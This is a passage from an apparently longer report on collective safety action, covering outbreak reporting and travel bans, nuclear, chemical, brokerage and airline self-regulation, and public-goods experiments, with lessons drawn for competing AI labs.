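On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later called Omicron. Its scientists had found the variant quickly because the country had an excellent sequencing network. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and others restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the restrictions punished the country for its scientific skill. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the variant was already in Europe by then. The United States lifted its restrictions at the end of December, when Omicron was already widespread there.

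In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda reported Ebola cases caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO declared an international emergency, thanked both governments for their frankness, and advised other states against any restrictions on travel or trade. WHO argued that closing borders pushes people towards unmonitored crossings and makes it harder to bring in help.

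Within days, the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the three countries for 90 days and linked the decision to the football World Cup. allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026) also lists bans by the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Jordan, the Bahamas and Taiwan. By then Uganda had 19 confirmed cases, 14 of them imported or among caregivers, and no known spread in the wider community.

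Uganda objected to the travel restrictions it faced after reporting Ebola, but it also imposed restrictions on travel to and from Congo. New Vision's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026) quotes Uganda's senior health official, Diana Atwine, protesting that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly". Uganda had itself suspended flights, buses and boats to Congo. In October, two months after its own outbreak ended, it also barred travellers who had been in Congo from passing through. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) reports that two people who had passed through Uganda after being in Congo had tested positive, one in Nigeria and one in Kenya.

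The neighbours had reason to be afraid. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had received reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in Congo. It is less clear whether bans help. Reza Khabook, a legal researcher, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that travel restrictions generally delay the spread of disease without preventing it, and that blanket bans by nationality are hard to reconcile with Article 43. A delay can still be useful if a country uses it to prepare. But that benefit goes to the country that imposes the ban, while discouraging future reports harms everyone.

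### The United States leaves, and the pandemic agreement stalls

The United States was WHO's largest contributor until its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. It had already rejected the 2024 amendments to the Regulations. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that WHO cut its base budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. China had promised an extra $500 million over five years, but seventeen months later there was no record of any payment.

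The United States was still exposed to disease after leaving WHO, and leaving may have reduced its warning time. Khabook links the cancellation of about 80% of the US development agency's global health awards to the loss of thousands of community health workers who had watched for outbreaks. American officials learned of the 2026 Ebola outbreak only after it had crossed a border. No authority could force the United States to keep contributing, whereas a landholder who stopped paying for the dikes could lose his farm. The remaining WHO members had to choose between paying more and accepting weaker surveillance.

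WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but they can't yet sign it because they haven't finished its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. The annex would apply the influenza Framework's approach to other diseases. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share. After the annex is complete, sixty states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

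Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. The main dispute, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), is over when a user's obligations should begin. More than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would impose enforceable duties on users as soon as they get access to a pathogen. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that this could slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to get their material elsewhere.

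In July, negotiators were considering two models. The African model would leave countries in control of their samples and raw data, while the European model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both would give each sample a permanent identifier linked to any genetic sequence from it, which could help close the gap in the influenza contracts. When talks resumed in September, almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening raised the need for contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found some convergence but no consensus, and negotiators had yet to decide whether to exclude influenza.

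In October the United States blocked a United Nations declaration on pandemic preparedness. *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026), from the strongly partisan World Socialist Web Site, reports that the head of the US disease control agency cited "divisive ideologies" and the unresolved dispute over pathogens and patents. The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing was still incomplete after the November round of talks, but WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that the remaining members aim to finish it by May 2027.

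### Did rewards and penalties change what states reported?

Laxminarayan and colleagues used meningitis records from 54 African countries as an unusually good test of how incentives affect disease reporting. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a $55 vaccine that many could not afford. Its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries known to have the disease, so a government that reported cases could make the journey harder for its own citizens. In 1996, WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

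After the Saudi rule, an extra 5.0% of countries stopped reporting any cases each year, compared with the earlier trend. Once reports could bring vaccine, an extra 6.2% started reporting each year. The fall in reporting after the Saudi rule was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the countries with a long history of large outbreaks. Governments outside the belt could more plausibly claim to have no meningitis.

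Laxminarayan and colleagues compared the figures with those for measles, which neither policy affected, to check whether reporting had changed in general. The rise after 1996 remained, at 6.6% a year, but the earlier fall shrank to 3.4% and was only weakly significant. The evidence that help encourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that penalties discourage it. WHO also standardised its reporting methods in 1996, which may explain part of the rise, and the researchers caution that this kind of study cannot prove causation.

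Help also has to be something the reporting country needs. Money for laboratories makes it easier to find an outbreak, but doesn't compensate anyone for announcing it. In the meningitis case, the vaccine protected the population and rewarded the government for reporting honestly. Congo and Uganda reported in 2026 without hope of such a reward, since no approved vaccine existed. However, secrecy would have been difficult in Uganda, where the first two cases were in intensive care in the capital.

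### The outbreaks nobody reported

In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea. Ten people caught it and three died. The Soviet Union was then the main donor of vaccine to the eradication campaign, but it kept the outbreak secret, and it became widely known only in 2002. A former Soviet general attributed the outbreak to a smallpox weapon test on a nearby island, though other experts have suggested a natural source.

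Historians know about Aralsk because the secret eventually came out. If governments hid twenty outbreaks, and fifteen died out unnoticed while five spread until somebody exposed them, the historical record would contain only the five. Concealment would seem to always fail, although it had worked three times out of four. SARS is the best-known concealment partly because it went badly wrong. Officials who have got away with concealment before may think the odds of success are much better than the published cases suggest.

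The same gap makes it hard to tell whether the 2005 Regulations made states more honest. Reports could also increase because there was more disease or because laboratories had improved. At Castellón, near Valencia, people could at least count the thefts their guards recorded, but nobody has a count of hidden outbreaks to compare with the reported ones.

A government that fails to report an outbreak may not have detected it, but from abroad this can look the same as hiding it. When WHO declared the Ebola emergency in May 2026, Congo had confirmed only eight cases in Ituri, a province affected by armed conflict. But eight of the first thirteen samples had tested positive, so WHO concluded that the outbreak might be much larger than detected.

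## Industry data: how firms have policed their own safety

In some industries, one company's accident can turn the public and lawmakers against all its competitors. Companies in this position have sometimes policed one another, and their record is the closest precedent for AI developers. In the two best-studied examples, nuclear power and chemicals, this policing began after a disaster at a single firm.

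### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) dates from 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says that a panel appointed by President Carter recommended creating it. The utilities pay for it themselves. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews, found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling.

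The book's title comes from Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that he was right because a country has other ways to generate electricity, so it can respond to one nuclear accident by closing every nuclear plant. Banks have less to fear from each other's failures, since governments think the economy can't do without them.

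The utilities also share the bill for an accident. If the damage exceeds the responsible plant's insurance, the federal Price-Anderson Act requires every other reactor owner to contribute.

INPO puts pressure on a badly run plant in several steps:

1. About every two years, a team of inspectors spends roughly two weeks at the plant, watching people work. Some of them are on loan from other utilities.
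2. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It keeps the rating confidential.
3. At an annual meeting closed to outsiders, INPO's president reveals the ratings to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a poor performer is embarrassed in front of everyone whose opinion matters to him.
4. The utilities' jointly owned insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about federal regulation, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.
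5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, can fine a plant or shut it down.

INPO's members elect its board each year. At the time of NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents from the member utilities. The arrangement resembles the one on Valencia's canals, where the guards answered to an official elected by the farmers. However, the public can't see how INPO rates the local reactor, while Valencia's farmers could watch their water court at work.

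### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much embarrassment can do to enforce safety. INPO had warned the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, about problems for years, but the company had not fixed them. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then reviewed the company's recovery plan and blamed its top management. The president resigned, the chief executive retired early, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

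Peer pressure therefore failed while the plant was still earning money, but helped remove the company's leaders after the government closed it. INPO has rarely taken its findings to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, count two occasions, one of which led to a shutdown. The threat of being reported may have led other plants to improve without INPO having to act on it, but that is hard to observe.

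### How much safer did the plants become?

American reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, according to Taylor and Wolak. They also note that the country had no major nuclear accident after Three Mile Island. They consider INPO a major reason for the improvement.

Output is an indirect measure of safety, though. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably well run, but it could also be putting off repairs. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators were gaining experience with a young technology. An INPO executive interviewed in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no group of non-members for comparison.

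INPO and the NRC have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's critics doubt that it was much of a check on the industry even before then. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had given in to the industry and left it to regulate itself. The NRC ordered the Peach Bottom shutdown that same year, so it could act, but perhaps only when the evidence was embarrassing enough.

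### When the plants faced competition

In INPO's early years, most of its members were regional monopolies whose prices the government set. A utility that skimped on safety could not win customers from its neighbour or keep all of the savings. In the weakest-link example, this means that g, the competitive gain from skimping, was close to zero. Taylor and Wolak similarly argue that regulated revenues limited the profit from taking risks.

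This began to change in the late 1990s, when about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the change to test the fear that competition would make plants less safe. She compared the trend in unsafe events at the reactors that changed hands with the trend at those that didn't. If unsafe events fell from 10 to 6 a year in the first group and from 10 to 8 in the second, this method would attribute a fall of 2 a year to the sales.

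Safety did not get worse and may have improved. The reactors that changed hands had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. Hausman thinks this is because a nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so each day of an unplanned shutdown costs the owner a lot of profit.

Unsafe events are rare, which makes Hausman's estimates imprecise. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Neither side found that competition had made the plants more dangerous.

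That is only partly reassuring. Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, and she stresses that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. Competition between power plants is also unusually mild. A reactor sells the same electricity as other plants at the going price and gains no lead over other reactors by starting up before its safety checks are finished, whereas an AI lab might gain a lead by releasing a model early.

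### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls found that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in 1989.

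Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. The codes required practices such as running a programme to reduce waste, but each company decided how much waste to cut. Companies graded their own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had never expelled a company for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

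King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. American law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they expected from a plant of its size making the same kind of product.

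Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong, as Olson's theory predicts, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But so were companies that polluted more than similar firms. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace.

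The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. However, a later study using a different method, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

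The same two economists found the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that between 1988 and 2001 the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, produced an estimate less than a quarter as large.

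The difference makes sense if firms do what is profitable. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its staff and gets into the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. Responsible Care seems to have worked better where b, the harm a firm expects to suffer itself, was already high.

### What happened to share prices

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much one chemical firm's accident cost the others. They took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal, and followed the share prices of 735 firms for five days after each one. They calculated the loss as the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected from the movement of the whole market.

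| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Close to zero |

After Bhopal, investors treated a small accident at one firm as bad news for the rest, but they largely stopped doing so under Responsible Care. The change came from member firms, whose accidents did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. Non-members benefited from this as much as members did, so the members had provided a public good even though others could free ride.

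Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, and many other things changed after 1989. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded and found no sign that they had.

Barnett and King suggest that the programme reassured investors mainly through communication, even if members were not polluting less. Members opened their plants to visitors and explained the dangers in advance, so an accident revealed less that was new to people. The drop in accidents may also have helped. But King and Lenox had warned that an association whose real concern is its reputation can try to improve public opinion without fixing the underlying problem. A fishermen's union can't do that, because publicity doesn't restore fish stocks.

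### Adding outside certification

The association gradually accepted that self-grading was not credible. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits. From 2005 every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

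Adding third-party certification to voluntary self-regulation made no measurable difference in two studies of plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants.

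One reason may be that the auditors certified management practices, so a plant could have its procedures in order and still pollute. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, an earlier draft by Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), suggests that companies were already taking the precautions against accidents that served their own interests. It also found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010, so the early benefit had either worn off or spread to nonmembers.

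The American Chemistry Council's own figures are much more favourable. In 2024 it announced that its members were four times safer than American manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall. But its members are mostly large companies, which may have safer plants for other reasons, so the comparison can't show how much the programme contributes.

### FINRA: self-regulation that firms cannot leave

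The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, and SAFA's planners have reportedly taken it as a model. It is a private non-profit, formed in 2007 by merging an older brokers' association with part of the New York Stock Exchange. But federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm that leaves FINRA has to stop doing that business.

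FINRA's members pay fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. It can fine a firm, suspend or bar an individual, and expel a firm. Anyone it punishes can appeal to a panel within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and finally to a court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Unlike INPO's board, FINRA's has more public representatives than industry ones.

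FINRA's disciplinary powers depend on the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body should not have the final word on whether a company may stay in business.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 1994 two economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept their profit margins wide. The brokers' association that later became FINRA ran that market and had not stopped the practice. In 1996 the SEC censured the association and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. Outsiders with access to the data had found the problem, and the SEC, as the backstop authority, had forced the association to deal with it. Neither safeguard worked against Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage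 belonged to the association for decades. The SEC examined his business but missed the fraud, which came to light only when he confessed in 2008.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides the best broad evidence. It used FINRA's public records to trace every American financial adviser from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterward, but many soon found work at another member firm. Previous offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Compulsory membership therefore does not get rid of bad actors. The data can't establish whether FINRA reduces misconduct, because there is no comparable group of brokers without a FINRA.

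Brokers also share less danger than nuclear operators do. One broker's fraud rarely threatens to close the others, so members have less reason to watch each other, and oversight has to depend more on legal compulsion.

### Airlines: sharing data about near misses

OpenAI's policy chief has cited airlines as a precedent for cooperation on safety. Pilots may be punished for admitting mistakes, much as governments may be for reporting epidemics, and the airlines' reporting system deals with this problem.

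After a crash near Washington in 1974, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, invited pilots to report errors. Many did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight data and staff reports through a non-profit. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot see a particular rival's data.

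A joint team of airlines, manufacturers and government agencies aimed to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80% in the decade to 2007, and reported a fall of 83%. Better aircraft and cockpit warning systems account for some of that, and nobody has isolated the effect of sharing data.

Collecting warnings doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records showing that helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had access to this data before the collision.

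### What separates the stronger records from the weaker

| Scheme | Can a firm stay out? | Who checks its safety or conduct? | What can happen to a firm that does badly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Hardly, because it needs insurance | Expert inspectors, some from rival utilities | Embarrassment, higher premiums, closure by the NRC |
| Responsible Care | Yes | The firm itself, then auditors from 2005 | Mild pressure and, in theory, expulsion from the association |
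| FINRA | No, by law | FINRA's examiners | Fines, or expulsion from the business |
| Airline data sharing | Yes | The FAA, helped by shared data | Nothing under the scheme itself, but the FAA can ground an airline |

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can both see how a firm behaves and punish it. The disappointing results of certification fit this conclusion, because the chemical industry's auditors could look at a firm's procedures but could not stop it from operating. At Peach Bottom, the NRC's power to shut down the plant seems to have mattered more than years of criticism from peers. FINRA's record shows that even strong formal powers are of limited use if examiners don't find the problem.

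INPO had other advantages besides its backstop. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and those members used similar technology and barely competed in its early years. Any of these advantages could explain its success, and we can't tell which from one nuclear industry. The mutual-hostage problem may explain why the utilities founded INPO, but the chemical firms feared much the same thing after Bhopal and built a far weaker programme.

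Comparing these cases also risks judging them by different standards. INPO's reputation rests on interviews and on improvement over time. Responsible Care would also look successful by that test, since the chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half in the programme's early years. It looks worse because hundreds of chemical firms stayed outside the programme and the law made both members and non-members publish their emissions, so researchers could see that non-members had improved at least as fast.

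## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a common loss

Economists can run the same game dozens of times and change one rule, whereas no one can observe how the flood of 1953 would have gone with better-funded dike boards. But economists have to run these experiments with students and small sums of money.

### A joint target and a probable loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40 (*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, 2008). In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they all risked losing it. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

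A player who paid a fair share of €20 had €20 left. The table compares this with what a player could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Risk of losing everything | Kept if all pay their share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups had no financial reason to reach the target at the two lower risks. They had a very good one at 90%, but half of them still failed. No player could raise €120 alone, so paying was worthwhile only for someone who trusted the others to pay too.

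In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and how they thought the game would end, even when the players came from different cultures. The messages kept willing players from giving up when the fund fell behind, but had no effect on determined free riders.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version and also tried unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60. Poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than richer ones. Olson's theory would suggest the reverse, since the richer players had more to lose.

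### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know this. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

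Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, while in others a spinning wheel set it between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought. The loss was also either fixed at €15 or drawn from between €10 and €20.

| What the players knew in advance | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
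|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold is known to be 150 chips and everyone else buys 15, a player who buys 14 saves €1 but loses €15. If the size of the loss is uncertain, the player still loses at least €10 to save €1.

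If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, however, each chip above 100 reduces the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth 0.01 × €15 = €0.15 to each member, and the chip also pays each member €0.05. The ten members together therefore gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, so the group should buy all 200, but the buyer gains only €0.20 and would rather leave the expensive chips to somebody else.

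Players also used their pledges differently depending on whether they knew the threshold. Of those who knew it, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one player broke a pledge. At least three-quarters of those who didn't know it bought fewer than they had pledged. Many had proposed ambitious targets to encourage the others.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that uncertainty about the threshold would do harm only above a certain level, and found that behaviour changed sharply around that level. With the payoffs above, it is reached when the possible thresholds span about 16 chips, because 15 ÷ 16 + 0.05 is roughly the €1 that an expensive chip costs.

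This seems to clash with the Dutch record, since landholders in medieval Holland kept building dikes although nobody knew how high the next storm surge would be. But Rijnland told them how high and wide to build and fined those who fell short, so each owner faced a known target even though the danger was uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for climate treaties, such as technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them, or trade restrictions on countries that stay out.

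AI developers don't know how capable a model has to be before they could lose control of it, and their estimates span a wide range. If they behaved like the students, they would announce generous commitments and then do less. Agreeing to pause when a model reaches a specific test result would give them a target they could all see. But they could set that threshold too high, and then a disaster might happen even if every lab complied.

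### The weakest-link game

In 1990 the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested the weakest-link model with groups of 14 to 16 people. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of this research, reproduce their payoffs. Each player picked a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned:

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number)

As in the earlier dike example, a unit of protection is worth twice what a unit of effort costs. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. But a player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 earns only $0.10.

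Over ten rounds, the groups' choices quickly fell to 1, though Hirshleifer would have expected them to settle on 7. Van Huyck and his co-authors then removed the cost of picking a high number, and most of the groups climbed to 7. When the cost returned, their choices fell again despite this recent success.

Pairs did much better, provided the same two people kept playing together. Players in larger groups again need more assurance about what the others will do. In a group of fifteen, picking 7 instead of 1 raises a player's expected earnings only if the player is about 95% sure that each of the other fourteen will also pick 7.

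Several other teams repeated the experiment with between 6 and 14 players and got the same collapse. Later experiments also found many ways to prevent it. Devetag and Ortmann list these among the changes that help:

- paying more for the best outcome, or charging less for effort
- letting players announce what they intend to do, even if the announcement costs nothing and binds nobody
- charging a fee to take part, which suggests that those who pay it expect to do well
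- showing everyone's choices, at least in small groups
- starting with a small group and adding members slowly, while telling newcomers about its past success

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because real groups can usually talk and meet repeatedly. The water boards fit this conclusion, since they kept far more than fifteen landholders at work on one dike.

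The conclusion may be too hopeful for competing AI labs. The players in this game could not gain at one another's expense, so g, the competitive gain from skimping, was zero. Talk can reassure players who want to cooperate but doubt that others will, though it helps much less when players would do better by skimping.

### Paying to punish free riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) studied an ordinary public good, where a player always earns more by free riding. Their 112 students played in groups of four. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and could put any number into a joint project. Each token contributed paid every member 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor lost a net 0.6.

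The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in varying order. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had given and could then assign points to one another. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10%. The punisher paid for the points assigned, from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

In groups that stayed together, average contributions fell to 3.2 tokens by the last round without punishment but rose to 18.2 with it, and 82.5% of the players gave everything they had. When the groups changed every round, punishment had a smaller effect, raising the average contribution from 3.7 tokens to 11.5. Players in these changing groups had almost no chance of benefiting later from a free rider's improved behaviour, but they still paid to punish, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger.

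The penalties rose with the size of the offence. In the stable groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points and lost about two-thirds of the round's earnings. Castellón, by contrast, fined its water thieves a few pennies. Anonymity may partly explain the difference, since a Spanish farmer had to face his neighbours the next day, while the students never learned who had given what. The students also couldn't follow a player from one round to the next, so this experiment provides little evidence about raising penalties for repeat offenders.

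### When people punish the cooperators

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players could pay one token to deduct three from another player. In the rounds with punishment, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in one city to 90% in another.

People treated free riders fairly similarly everywhere. Cities differed mainly in how often people punished members who had given at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Athens and Muscat, and in some cities it cancelled out the benefit of having punishment. Revenge seems to be one cause, because players who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round. Punishment of cooperators was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things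 like tax evasion.

The man at Castellón who repeatedly made and faced accusations of water theft may be an example of this, though he may instead have been accused often because he stole a lot of water. The long-lived irrigation systems and water boards mostly left punishment to guards, inspectors and courts, which makes revenge harder. If AI labs had to accuse one another directly, each accusation could lead to a counter-accusation, and outsiders would struggle to tell which were honest.

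### Choosing to be punished

In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose whether to play in a group that allowed punishment, a choice Fehr and Gächter's players did not have. They played in populations of twelve for 30 rounds. Before each round, each player joined either a group without sanctions or one whose members could pay to punish or reward each other.

Most people first chose the group without sanctions. Free riding spread in that group, while the group with sanctions cooperated and earned more, and players gradually moved to it. Giberson's *Punish or Perish?* quotes the researchers' summary that the sanction-free group ended up "fully depopulated". *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023) repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories reproduced the result, and the other two found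 a weaker effect in the same direction.

This supports the idea that people can come to accept penalties they would not have chosen at first, as the Dutch landholders apparently did. But each group in the experiment kept its earnings to itself, so a player who avoided the sanctions also missed the benefits. A service that shares threat information only with its members could work the same way, but a pause in AI development could not, because a lab that refuses to join still benefits from its rivals' caution and may also overtake them.

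### Upstream and downstream players

Irrigation games also give players unequal positions. *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons* (Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas, 2011) compares versions of the game played by students in Arizona and by villagers in Colombia and Thailand. Five players first decide how much to invest in a shared canal, and their total investment determines how much water it carries. They then take water in order, starting with the player at the head of the canal.

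Upstream players took more than an equal share in all three places. Downstream players tolerated this up to a point, but they stopped investing if upstream players took too much, which left everyone with less water. The groups that did well were those whose upstream players limited how much they took.

This agrees closely with the field studies, where upstream farmers needed their neighbours' labour to repair the dam or their cooperation to control pests. The result is also harder to dismiss as peculiar to students because villagers took part. But the mechanism works only if the weaker players supply something the stronger ones need. A leading AI lab may need nothing from a lab that is far behind, except that it not cause a disaster.

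### Role-playing an AI race

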